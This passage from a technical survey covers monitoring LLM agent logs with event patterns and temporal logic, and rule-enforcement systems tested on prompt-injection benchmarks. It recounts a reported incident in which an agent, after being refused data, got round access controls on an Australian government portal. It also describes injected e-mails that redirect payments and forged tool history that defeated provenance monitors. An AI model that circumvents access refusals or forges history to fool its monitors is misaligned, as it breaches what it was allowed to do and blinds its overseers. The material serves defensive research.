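The windows in that test lasted at most 110 seconds, much shorter than a day of an agent's work. *Composite Event Recognition for Maritime Monitoring* (Pitsikalis, Artikis and colleagues, 2019) used longer windows to monitor ships off the French port of Brest. After a preliminary step removed uninformative position signals, RTEC processed a 16-hour window of more than 50,000 events in under a second on one core of a desktop computer.

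The volume of agent logs is unlikely to strain such a system. If each of the roughly 18,000 traces that Snowflake processes in a day had 100 events, the average would be about 21 events a second. Patterns that compare many things with one another are a bigger concern. In the surveillance test, every composite event involved a pair of people or objects, so increasing the number of people and objects from 10 to 100 raised the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

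### Effects that arrive later

Some effects come long after the event that causes them. An approval might lapse after a day, or a link might expire. Mantenoglou (2026), in *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition*, works with a version of the Event Calculus that has a predicate for this, `fi`. The fact

```
fi(status(R) = approved, status(R) = lapsed, 24)
```

makes an approval lapse 24 time units after it starts, unless something ends it sooner. A further predicate, `p`, lets a renewed approval restart the clock.

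Mantenoglou translates these patterns into Temporal Datalog, a simple rule language in which every fact carries a time, and proves that the translated patterns give the same answers as the originals. He does the same for patterns in LARS, a language for reasoning about streams. One program could then run both kinds of pattern.

The program he proposes builds a graph in which each node applies one rule at one moment, and it works out from the rules how long each node is needed. If no rule uses a fact from more than $k$ steps earlier, the program can delete a node for that fact $k+1$ steps after the node's time. Inertia uses only the previous step, because a fluent holds now if it held a moment ago and nothing ended it. The program can therefore delete the export's node almost at once while `in_file(c.csv)` continues to hold. Unlike with RTEC, users don't have to guess a window length.

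The translation's drawback for agent logs is the number of conditions it generates. To check that nothing cancelled an effect during a delay of $d$ steps, it needs $d-1$ separate conditions, or twice as many if renewals can postpone the effect. For a 24-hour delay in a log that counts minutes, this means 1,439 conditions, or 2,878 with renewals. Counting in hours would cut 1,439 to 23, but the export and the compression would then fall in the same hour. Because a fluent holds only from the time step after its start, the rules would not detect the connection between them.

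Mantenoglou proves his method correct but doesn't time it, so it is unclear whether it is faster than RTEC. The method also assumes that events arrive in order, so it doesn't yet handle an approval that arrives late, which RTEC can.

### Automata and partial matches

Many other systems, such as the open-source library FlinkCEP, compile a pattern into an automaton, which is a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition requires a particular kind of event. For the four-call pattern, an export moves the automaton from state 0 to state 1, a compression moves it to state 2, a share link to state 3, and an outside message to state 4, which completes the match.

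A plain automaton compares only event types. To follow the data, the system has to store values with each partial match, which is a copy of the pattern with only some of its steps matched so far. In the invented log, one partial match stores `c.csv` at 09:00, then adds `c.zip` at 09:20 and *L* at 11:00. At 15:00 the system compares the link in the message with *L*. The approval at 08:30 comes before the pattern's first step, so the system also needs a list of approvals to check at the end, or it will flag the benign twin too.

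Real logs have other events in between, and systems differ in what they do with them.

- Strict selection requires each step to follow the previous one immediately. Any other event ends the partial match.
- Next-match selection skips events that don't fit and takes the first one that does.
- Any-match selection also considers skipping an event that fits, so it tries every combination.

Strict selection misses the leak if the agent checks a calendar at 10:00, and an attacker could easily arrange such a call. Next-match selection ignores the calendar check, but a decoy link can defeat it. Suppose the agent creates two links to `c.zip`, at 11:00 and 11:05, and sends the second. Next-match selection has already taken the first link, so it only accepts a message that contains that link. Any-match selection keeps a partial match for each link and catches the leak.

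Trying every combination can take a lot of computation. For example, a stream might contain 100 exports, then 100 compressions, then 100 share links, then 100 outside messages, with each of 100 files going through each step once.

| Selection | Matches on event type alone | Matches when all four events concern the same file |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0 |
| Next match | 100 | 100 |
| Any match | 100⁴ = 100,000,000 | 100 |

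Any-match selection on event types alone would hold 1,010,100 partial matches before the first message. Next-match selection on types gives 100 matches, which looks reasonable, but they all use the same first compression, link and message, so at most one describes the real history of a file. Strict selection finds nothing because a second compression follows the first.

Joining on the file fixes both problems, but it needs a log that connects `c.csv`, `c.zip` and *L*. The accuracy of a pattern search and the amount of computation it takes therefore both depend on the fields for objects and results, which OpenTelemetry leaves off by default.

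An automaton can also give a warning before the pattern is complete. Alevizos and colleagues attach a Markov chain, a model of which event tends to follow which, and use it to estimate how many more events will pass before a match. As a simplified case, suppose the automaton is in state 3 and each new event has an independent 5% chance of being the missing message. The chance of a match within the next 20 events is then

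$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

In tests on card fraud and ship movements, forecasts were generally more precise when more of the pattern had occurred. For the invented log, such a forecast could arrive at 11:00, four hours before the leak. But it estimates whether the four calls will happen, and they also happen in the benign twin.

### A refusal, then another way in

A real incident illustrates Chetan Arora's simpler pattern, in which an agent is denied access and then tries another way in. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent researching health spending gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for health statistics. The government said the agent had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Both the government and OpenAI say there is no evidence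 that it accessed patients' data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

In Event Calculus rules, a fluent can store the route *P* by which agent *A* failed to get object *O*. The pattern is complete when *A* later gets *O* by a different route.

```
initiatedAt(refused(A, O) = P, T) <-
    happensAt(denied(A, O, P), T).

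terminatedAt(refused(A, O) = P, T) <-
    happensAt(granted(A, O), T).

happensAt(other_route(A, O), T) <-
    happensAt(obtained(A, O, Q), T),
    holdsAt(refused(A, O) = P, T),
    Q != P.
```

These rules fit the incident as both TechRadar and Asianet Newsable describe it. In TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent failed to get some of the information it was seeking and then circumvented the restriction. Asianet Newsable reports that the access controls were on the Medicare portal itself.

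But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and only then turned to the Medicare portal. On that account, *O* changes between the refusal and the success, so the rules produce no match. An analyst could loosen them to cover any health data from any agency, but this would produce many more harmless matches.

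Harmless matches are easy to find even for the tight version. An agent's login expires, the server refuses it, and the agent logs in again through another page. A website blocks automated visitors, so the agent takes the same table from the agency's annual report. An agent without access to a folder might ask for the file by e-mail, as a human colleague would. In each case, the agent is refused and then takes another route that is allowed.

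Requiring several refusals would remove some of these. The pattern might still fit the incident, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described repeated refusals, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report that relays Reuters. But an agent with an expired login may also be refused five times. The better test is whether anyone had authorised the second route, but a log of tool calls often doesn't include that information.

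The number of runs makes this more pressing. Information Age reports that OpenAI had reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. If the pattern matched only one harmless run in 100,000, it would still produce 10,000 false alarms per billion runs.

### Who writes the patterns

Most patterns come from experts. Pitsikalis and colleagues wrote theirs with maritime specialists. Their pattern for a rendezvous at sea, for example, requires two ships to be close together, both slow or stopped, and far from ports and the coast, for a minimum time. The specialists then checked the system's detections of five activities in one month of data and agreed with 3,345 of 3,351. Precision was lowest for rendezvous, at 0.963 (52 of 54).

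These are good results, but nobody had labelled all the activities in the data, so the researchers couldn't tell how many the patterns had missed. The specialists also judged only whether two ships had met, not whether they were smuggling. The equivalent for an agent would be confirming that it exported, compressed, linked and sent, which is also true of the benign twin.

The fleet specialists who worked with Tsilionis and colleagues had some idea of the events they wanted to detect but were not always clear about the exact conditions. It helped that they could read the rules, which they sometimes changed directly. Alevizos and colleagues call writing patterns by hand "tedious and error-prone" and note that experts often cannot supply a pattern at all.

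The alternative they offer is to learn the rules from labelled streams. Their system OLED takes a positive example, say a confirmed leak, and lists everything that was true at the time. It then starts with a rule that has no conditions, which matches everything, and adds conditions from the list one by one, keeping those that best separate leaks from other activity. OLED reads the stream once. To decide when it has seen enough to pick the best condition, with error margin $\epsilon$ and a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, it needs on the order of

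$$N = \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

examples, so halving the margin quadruples the number. A second system, OSLα, looks at the composite events that its current rules get wrong, searches for conditions that would have explained them, and gives each new rule a weight. By 2018, Alevizos and colleagues had tested both on activities in video, ships, card fraud and traffic, and reported that they could match the accuracy of hand-written patterns.

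The result may not carry over to agents, because the learner can only find conditions that appear in its data. If trained on AgentDojo, it could never learn that an approval makes a payment harmless. It might instead learn an incidental feature of the benchmark, such as a payee's name that recurs in the attacks.

A language model can instead read each call and its result and produce the typed event. The analyst still writes the pattern, and an automaton matches the events against it. This suits a call like `python cleanup.py`, because a model that can open the script may detect that it deletes backups. The model only has to classify one call at a time, since the automaton tracks the earlier ones. A person can also inspect the list of events to see which one caused a flag.

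However, if the model assigns the correct type to each call 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four calls in the invented log right $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the time. Misclassifying the compression hides a leak, while an error about the approval leads to a false report of one. An attacker who can write text that the agent reads may also be able to write text that misleads the model assigning the types.

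### Plans that nobody has thought of

The main objection to patterns is that they miss plans no one has anticipated. The four-call pattern misses an agent that pastes the customer records into a public forum, because that agent never creates a share link. Adding a pattern for forum posts would not catch an agent that used yet another method.

A pattern can describe stages instead of particular calls. The leak consists of collecting data, packaging it, making it available and telling someone. If an analyst knows five ways of doing each, there are $5^4 = 625$ exact sequences, but a pattern over stages covers them all with a list of 20 methods. A new method at one stage still prevents a match unless the pattern allows for a missing stage. The pattern is also less specific, because much office work involves collecting, packaging and sending data. Security teams make similar trade-offs in the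 correlation rules they run over logs from many machines.

A pattern can also describe the effect rather than the plan, as the rendezvous pattern does for ships. In the invented log, the effect is that someone outside the company becomes able to read customer data without approval. A pattern for that effect covers the link, the forum, an e-mail attachment and methods that nobody has used yet. This seems to me the stronger answer, and it largely meets the objection for known kinds of damage.

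An effect pattern needs more information from the log. To detect that an outsider has gained access, a program needs the state of the data before and after each call in every system the agent can reach. A company can record this for its own file store. In the Medicare case, the corresponding effect was that the agent obtained non-public files, and the agent's operator may have no reliable record of which files on someone else's server are public. An effect pattern also matches only when the effect occurs, so it can prevent the leak only if the monitor checks calls before they reach the mail tool.

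Pattern matching on typed events cannot detect harm that lies in the content of a file or message, because the events don't record that content. To catch a subtle flaw that an agent puts into a program, an analyst would first need an event type for "flawed code", and most of the difficulty is in deciding when to assign that type.

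## Checking rules about order and time with temporal logic

A rule states a condition that permitted work must meet, unlike a pattern, which describes what harm looks like. An obligation is a rule that requires something to happen before a given action, such as an approval before customer data goes to an outside recipient. Temporal logic can state obligations in a form that a program can check one event at a time.

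### Statements about a finite trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, combines yes-or-no statements about single events, such as "this event is an approval", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for order. The original logic describes infinite traces, but an agent's run ends, so most of the systems below use LTL$_f$, a version for finite traces. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) defines the forward-looking operators of LTL$_f$, which are the first four in the table. The other three look backwards.

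| Formula | True at event *i* if |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ (next) | there is a next event and $\varphi$ holds there |
| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds at *i* or at some later event |
| $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds at *i* and at every later event |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ holds at *i* or at some later event, and $\varphi$ holds at every event from *i* up to that point |
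| $\bullet\varphi$ (previously) | there is an event directly before *i* and $\varphi$ holds there |
| $\blacklozenge\varphi$ (once) | $\varphi$ holds at *i* or at some earlier event |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ (since) | $\psi$ holds at *i* or at some earlier event, and $\varphi$ holds at every event after that one, up to and including *i* |

The backward-looking operators suit obligations, because by the time the agent sends a message, everything the rule refers to has either happened or not. They are also cheap to check. "Since" is true now if its right side holds now, or if its left side holds now and the whole formula held one step ago. If $v_i$ is the value of $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ at event $i$, then

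$$v_i = \psi_i \lor (\varphi_i \land v_{i-1}), \qquad v_0 = \text{false}.$$

The monitor stores only $v_{i-1}$, a single bit, however long the trace gets. If $\psi$ is "an employee approves the recipient" and $\varphi$ is "nobody withdraws the approval", the formula becomes true at the approval and stays true until a withdrawal. This is the Event Calculus's law of inertia in a different notation. "Once" is the special case in which the left side is always true.

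### Adding data and clock time

Plain LTL would need a separate statement for every possible recipient, and it has no clock. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables, which range over the data in events, and time limits on the operators. In MFOTL, the company's rule for outside recipients could be

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall r, L.\ \Big(\text{send}(r,L) \land \text{outside}(r) \rightarrow \neg\text{withdraw}(r)\ \mathsf{S}_{[0,\,24\text{h}]}\ \text{approve}(r)\Big).$$

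In words, the agent may send link *L* to an outside recipient *r* only if somebody has approved that recipient in the past 24 hours and nobody has withdrawn the approval since. The table applies the "since" part to the recipient in the invented log.

| Time | Event | Value in the harmful log | Value in the benign twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 (benign twin only) | An employee approves *r* | no such event | true, because the right side holds |
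| 09:00 | Export | false | true, because nobody withdrew the approval and the formula held at 08:30 |
| 09:20 | Compression | false | true |
| 11:00 | Creation of the link | false | true |
| 15:00 | Message to *r* | false, so the log breaks the rule | true, so the message complies |

To check the time limit, the monitor stores when each recipient was last approved. The approval in the twin is six and a half hours old at 15:00. If the company had set the limit at six hours, the twin would break the rule too.

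This obligation covers every link that goes outside, whatever is behind it. To restrict it to customer data, the analyst can add a condition that traces the link back to the export:

$$\exists f,g.\ \blacklozenge\Big(\text{link}(g,L) \land \blacklozenge\big(\text{compress}(f,g) \land \blacklozenge\,\text{export}(\text{customers},f)\big)\Big).$$

Like the five Event Calculus rules in the previous section, this condition misses an archive that the agent compresses twice.

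Kekatos and colleagues checked MFOTL rules with MonPoly, an existing program for this logic. MonPoly used at most 14 megabytes of memory and processed at least 52,000 events a second, so speed is not an obstacle here either.

### Verdicts that can still change

While the agent is still working, a monitor has only the beginning of the trace, and later actions may change whether the trace satisfies the rule. Winkler and colleagues distinguish four verdicts.

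| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | The trace satisfies the rule, and no continuation can change that |
| Currently satisfied | The trace satisfies the rule, but some continuation would break it |
| Currently violated | The trace does not satisfy the rule, but some continuation would |
| Permanently violated | The trace does not satisfy the rule, and no continuation can repair it |

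At 11:00, the harmful log currently satisfies the approval rule because the agent hasn't sent anything. At 15:00, it permanently violates the rule, so an approval at 16:30 would not undo the violation.

A rule can also require a later action, such as deleting the exported file at some point after every export, written as $\mathsf{G}(\text{export} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{delete})$. The log currently violates this rule from 09:00 onward, but the violation can't become permanent while the run continues, because the agent could still delete the file. The monitor can therefore give a final verdict only when the run ends, so without a deadline the rule is of little use for an agent that runs for weeks.

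There are two standard ways to compute these verdicts. One is to rewrite the formula after each event into whatever remains to be checked. Let $a$ stand for an approval of the recipient and $s$ for a message to the recipient. "No message before an approval" is then

$$(\neg s\ \mathsf{U}\ a) \lor \mathsf{G}\neg s.$$

The rewriting step for "until" replaces $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ with "$\psi$ held at this event, or $\varphi$ held at this event and $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ still has to hold from the next event". In the harmful log, the export, the compression and the link leave the formula unchanged because none of them is an approval or a message. The message at 15:00 makes both sides of the "or" false, so the formula becomes "false", which is a permanent violation. In the twin, the approval at 08:30 turns the formula into "true".

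What remains isn't always so simple, and the monitor may need a solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy it. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, a number must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point. If the number goes from 0 to 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied, because the number can't fall back to 2. A monitor that only checks the trace so far would report that the number hasn't reached 2 yet.

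The other way is to compile the formula into an automaton before the run starts. The approval rule needs three states: waiting, approved and broken. An approval moves the automaton from waiting to approved, and a message moves it from waiting to broken. The compiler also works out the verdict for each state, so at run time the monitor only follows the transitions.

The automaton is faster once built, but its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on 3,637 pairs of formulas and traces from business-process logs, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. Each formula combined many constraints.

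| Method | Pairs finished in time | Median time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton (the faster of two libraries) | 2,621 (72%) | 0.01 s |
| Rewriting | 3,535 (97%) | 0.19 s |
| Rewriting while the automaton is under construction | 3,577 (98%) | 0.11 s |

For formulas that compare numbers, no method can give a verdict in every case, because the general problem is undecidable. Rewriting still finished 32 of 36 such examples, while the automaton finished 19.

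A company can mostly avoid large formulas by checking each rule separately. But separate monitors would not report a conflict between two rules that can each still be satisfied when no continuation of the log satisfies both. For example, one rule might require the agent to notify a client after an incident, while another forbids all outside messages until a review that nobody has scheduled.

### What plain temporal logic cannot count

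LTL can express a small fixed limit, but only by spelling it out. "At most two transfers" is

$$\neg\mathsf{F}\big(t \land \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}(t \land \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,t)\big),$$

which says that there is no transfer followed by another followed by a third. A limit of 100 needs 101 nested conditions. Without a fixed limit, LTL cannot express that the agent closed as many connections as it opened, or even that it made an even number of calls. It can't add up amounts either, so a plan that moves money in many small payments, each below the approval threshold, satisfies any rule about single payments.

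Monitors therefore do the counting outside the temporal formula or extend the logic. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) keep counters alongside the automaton. Before each step, their program compares the counter with its limit and passes the automaton only the yes-or-no result. MonPoly can count events in a sliding time window. Kekatos and colleagues used this for a rule that flags the third command to the same device within six hours. On a log with commands at hours 0, 2 and 5, MonPoly flagged the one at hour 5, and it flagged none when the commands were more than six hours apart.

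Because none of the public collections has real timestamps, they wrote that log themselves, along with the logs for their tests of time limits. In those tests, MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. The tests show that the logic can express such rules and that MonPoly evaluates them correctly, but not how often real agents break them.

### Five general obligations on recorded attacks

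The recorded runs in AgentDojo and STAC allowed a larger test. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five obligations that do not depend on any particular tool. Each has the form

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall a.\ \big(\text{risky}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big),$$

where "risky" stands for one of the five risky classes in their keyword lists, such as payments or exports. They then replayed the traces through the monitor.

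| Collection | Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, flagged at the harmful last step | 483 | 347 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs by GPT-4o | 123 | 36 | 29.3% |

With so few benign runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. Results also varied across the 22 models in AgentDojo, with detection rates from 48% to 92% and false-positive rates from 17% to 35%.

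Three other monitors also flagged exactly 347 of the STAC chains. One has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and another works by a different method. Their agreement is good evidence that the monitors compute the formulas correctly, but any mistake in the rules or in the types assigned to events would affect all four.

The detection rates look respectable for five rules that nobody tailored to the attacks. But they owe almost nothing to temporal logic. A trace breaks an obligation when

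$$\text{risky}(a) \land \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a).$$

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the second half of the condition is always true and the condition reduces to $\text{risky}(a)$. A list of forbidden tool names would give the same results. The condition reduces in the same way for all but six chains in STAC.

This is why false positives depend so heavily on what ordinary work looks like.

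| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| General workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, most legitimate tasks involve a payment or another risky action, so the monitor flags four out of five ordinary runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules suit sorting runs for human review rather than blocking calls. Even for sorting, the rules may work poorly in a bank, because reviewers would have to look at most ordinary runs.

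### Where the payee came from

Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the transaction history includes the supplier's account. In the attacked run, an e-mail contains a planted instruction to pay a different account, whose number appears in the e-mail but not in the transaction history.

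A rule about payments alone treats both runs alike, and nobody has approved anything in either. But the trace does record where the account number came from, which is its provenance. The researchers therefore replaced the payment obligation with one that is broken only when the agent pays somebody it has no record of:

$$\text{transfer}(p) \land \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{known\_payee}(p).$$

A payee counts as known if the account number appeared earlier in a structured field, such as the recipient field of a past transaction. A similar rule applies to e-mails sent to addresses that have not appeared in a directory or calendar.

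| Rule, tested alone on GPT-4o's runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any export | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| E-mail to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule nearly halves the false positives and lowers detection by about nine percentage points. The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks, because with only 25 benign runs, five changed verdicts shift the false positive rate by 20 points. In a larger pool of 700 benign banking runs by many models, the payee rule removed 75 false positives, which lowered the rate by about 11 points.

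Kekatos and colleagues also report that this change is highly significant, because all 75 changed verdicts were improvements. The significance test adds little, since no verdict could have changed for the worse. The payee rule is the payment rule with one more condition, so it can't flag a benign run that the payment rule passes.

Most of the remaining false positives come from how "known" is defined, which can't distinguish a first payment to an honest supplier from a payment to a thief. The new rules also have less effect when they run alongside the other general obligations, because a benign run that no longer triggers one rule may still trigger another. Over all four settings, they lowered benign firing from 29.0% to 24.2% and detection from 69.9% to 69.4%.

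### How early the warning comes

A monitor that checks calls before they run can stop an attack even if it flags only the final harmful call, but one that reads the log after a short delay has to detect an earlier sign of the attack. Kekatos and colleagues measured when the five general obligations first fired.

| First flag | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
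| At that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

When the warning came early in AgentDojo, the median lead was one call and the longest was 13. One call may be enough for a program to pause the agent, but not for a person to read the trace. STAC's warnings come late by design, because every step before the last is supposed to be harmless. (Seven of its chains triggered a rule only at an earlier step, which is why the table has 354 flagged chains and not 347.)

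The 52.4% probably overstates how often the rules detect an attack in progress. In AgentDojo, the agent has both the user's task and the attacker's planted task to do. If the user asked it to pay a bill, the rule about payments fires on that payment, and the flag counts as an early warning of whatever the attacker's instruction causes later. Pramod and colleagues score their own monitors more strictly, counting a flag only after the agent's first harmful commitment. That score would exclude such cases.

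### When an attacker can write the history

The payee rule relies on the trace's record of past events, which includes text from outsiders. Kekatos and colleagues found that forged history defeated their first provenance rules on 94–99% of the runs those rules had flagged. The attack deceives only the monitor and doesn't change the agent's behavior.

Their repair ties each piece of trusted data to a question that the agent asked. A payee now counts as known only if the account number came back as the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made. If $t$ identifies a lookup, the new definition is

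$$\text{known}(p) \leftrightarrow \bullet\big(\text{lookup}(t) \land \mathsf{X}\,\text{result}(t,p)\big),$$

which requires the event directly before to be the lookup $t$ and the current event to be its result. Data that merely looks like a tool's output no longer qualifies, because it doesn't answer any lookup.

With this definition, the same forgeries never worked, and the numbers of detections and false positives stayed exactly the same. Tests on ordinary traces therefore can't show whether a monitor uses the weak definition or the repaired one, and a company would have to attack its own monitor to find out.

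Kekatos and colleagues note that the repair does not help against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. They propose further conditions, such as requiring that a contact was known before the session began, that an approval specifies the exact payee and amount, and that the user explicitly confirms any new payee. They could not test these conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

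### Checking a call before it runs

Replaying a log shows what a rule would have flagged, but not how an agent responds to a refusal. Several newer systems check each proposed call as the agent works and notify it when a call breaks a rule.

These systems differ first in who writes the rules. In Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers write them in a small language with predicates such as `Before`, `After` and `Seq`. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) expect domain experts to write formulas over tool calls, although in their own tests a program generated the rules from a correct example of each task. In ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, a language model drafts rules from policy documents, using a fixed list of predicates. A program then translates each draft back into plain language, and a person reviews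 it. Xiao and colleagues call these rules "contracts" because each one separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its environment, for example that a policy service returns valid information.

Rules are hard to write correctly. One policy in τ-bench's retail tasks says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues print a version that accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". As printed, this condition doesn't check that the customer already had the card, so a monitor that enforced it perfectly would still allow refunds that the policy forbids.

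The systems also differ in what they can check. AgentLTL's rules cover the order and number of calls, their arguments and their results. Agent-C can also query the tools' current state. For the refund rule, it looks up in the shop's database how the customer originally paid, which the trace may not contain. These queries partly make up for the state fields missing from agent logs, but someone has to write a query function for each fact. ContrAgent's predicates include counts, permissions and text patterns in messages.

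When a call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. If the operator hosts the model, Agent-C can go back to the last acceptable part of the call. With a commercial model, it must resend the whole prompt, so every retry costs money. ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a message to the agent identifying the broken rule and, where possible, what to do instead.

AgentLTL has a mild and a strict setting. In the mild setting, it blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent makes it again. Elkoussy and Perez tested this setting on seven models and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Compliance rose for five models, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96, and fell slightly for two that were already doing well. In the strict setting, AgentLTL ends the run after repeated violations. Three models scored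 lower this way than with no enforcement, because they could no longer recover from their mistakes. The tasks were artificial arithmetic procedures without an attacker, so the scores measure how well agents follow instructions rather than how well the rules detect harm.

Agent-C raised compliance with τ-bench's policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The perfect scores are largely by design, since Agent-C discards any call that breaks the rules. The agents also completed more tasks within the policy, which is more informative. Claude's rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 70.6%. The restrictions seem to have steered the agents back to the correct procedure.

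Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two alternatives on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
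| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker agent, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. These results are strong, but they come from a domain where the procedure is explicit and the rules follow it closely. The same rules did worse in a replay of recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, where they caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Correcting the most important predicate by hand added only 0.3 points. Most of the misses came from requirements that no rule covered. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, the company whose software ContrAgent derives from.

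Another test of ContrAgent replayed AgentDojo's attacks. ContrAgent blocked a call with side effects if the call's target came from a tool's output, was not mentioned by the user, and was not among the task's legitimate targets. For GPT-4o, this cut the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1% and lowered the share of benign tasks completed from 72.6% to 71.8%. The check took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

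This is far better than the payee rule, which flagged 24% of benign runs, but ContrAgent took the legitimate targets from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list what each task is supposed to change. A company has no such list for future tasks, so it would have to ask someone which recipients are legitimate, which amounts to asking for approval. A variant let only 0.79% of attacks through, but it had learned its rules from the same attacks, so that figure doesn't show how well it would stop new ones. Across all models, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted a misleading reply.

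| System | Who writes the rules | What it checks | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | Experts, or a program given a correct example | Order, number, arguments and results of calls | Mild enforcement raised compliance for 5 of 7 models | Expert time, and abandoned runs in the strict setting |
| Agent-C | Developers | Earlier calls and the tools' current state | 100% compliance on τ-bench, with more tasks completed | Query functions for the tools, and repeated generation |
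| ContrAgent | A language model, with human review | Calls, results, counts, permissions and text patterns | 98% of forbidden SOPBench tasks blocked | 0.16 ms per call on AgentDojo, plus human review |

A run can break a rule without causing harm. Xiao and colleagues also checked recorded runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against 37 rules from its policy documents. Among Claude 3.7's runs that reached the correct result, 97–99% broke at least one rule, namely a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that ban included, there was no task that the model completed without a violation in all four attempts. With it excluded, the model did so on 19–59% of tasks, depending on the domain.

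## Events seen on video and events read from a log

Event patterns and temporal rules both start from a list of events that another program has produced. For an agent that calls tools, the software that runs the tools already logs most of these events. For video, a program first has to infer the events from the pixels. Researchers worked on composite events in video well before anyone logged language-model agents, and many of the methods for handling uncertain events come from that work.

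### From pixels to composite events

A video system usually works in three stages. A detector scores what it finds in each frame, for example 0.9 for a person at certain coordinates or 0.7 for walking. A tracker then links detections in successive frames that seem to belong to the same person or object, and gives them a shared identifier. Finally, a symbolic layer such as the Event Calculus matches patterns against the resulting stream.

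CAVIAR is the set of 28 staged surveillance videos that Artikis and colleagues used to test the speed of RTEC. Its stream records, every 40 milliseconds, who is walking, running, standing still or moving on the spot, and where. Under one rule, a person has left an object behind if the object appears, does not move, and has a person near it. The tracker does not follow an object while somebody carries it, so the object "appears" when that person puts it down.

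People had annotated the activities by hand, so the speed test doesn't show how accurate a system would be with a real camera and detector.

With a real detector, errors compound. If a pattern needs five detections, and each is correct with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the chance that all five are correct is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

Each detection would have to be correct about 98% of the time to get all five right 90% of the time. Video has an advantage because an activity usually lasts many frames, so a detector that misses it in one frame may find it in the next.

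### Carrying uncertainty through time

The simplest way to handle a detector's scores is to discard the low ones and treat the rest as certain. *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (Skarlatidis, Artikis and colleagues, 2012) describes Prob-EC, a version of the event calculus that keeps the scores as probabilities. Prob-EC multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold. If either of two events could have started a fluent, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the fluent holds with probability $p + q - pq$.

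In the paper's example, two people, Mike and Sarah, are "moving together" once they both walk close to each other in roughly the same direction. The example treats their positions as certain and their activities as uncertain.

| Frame | What the detector reports | Probability that they are moving together afterwards |
|---|---|---|
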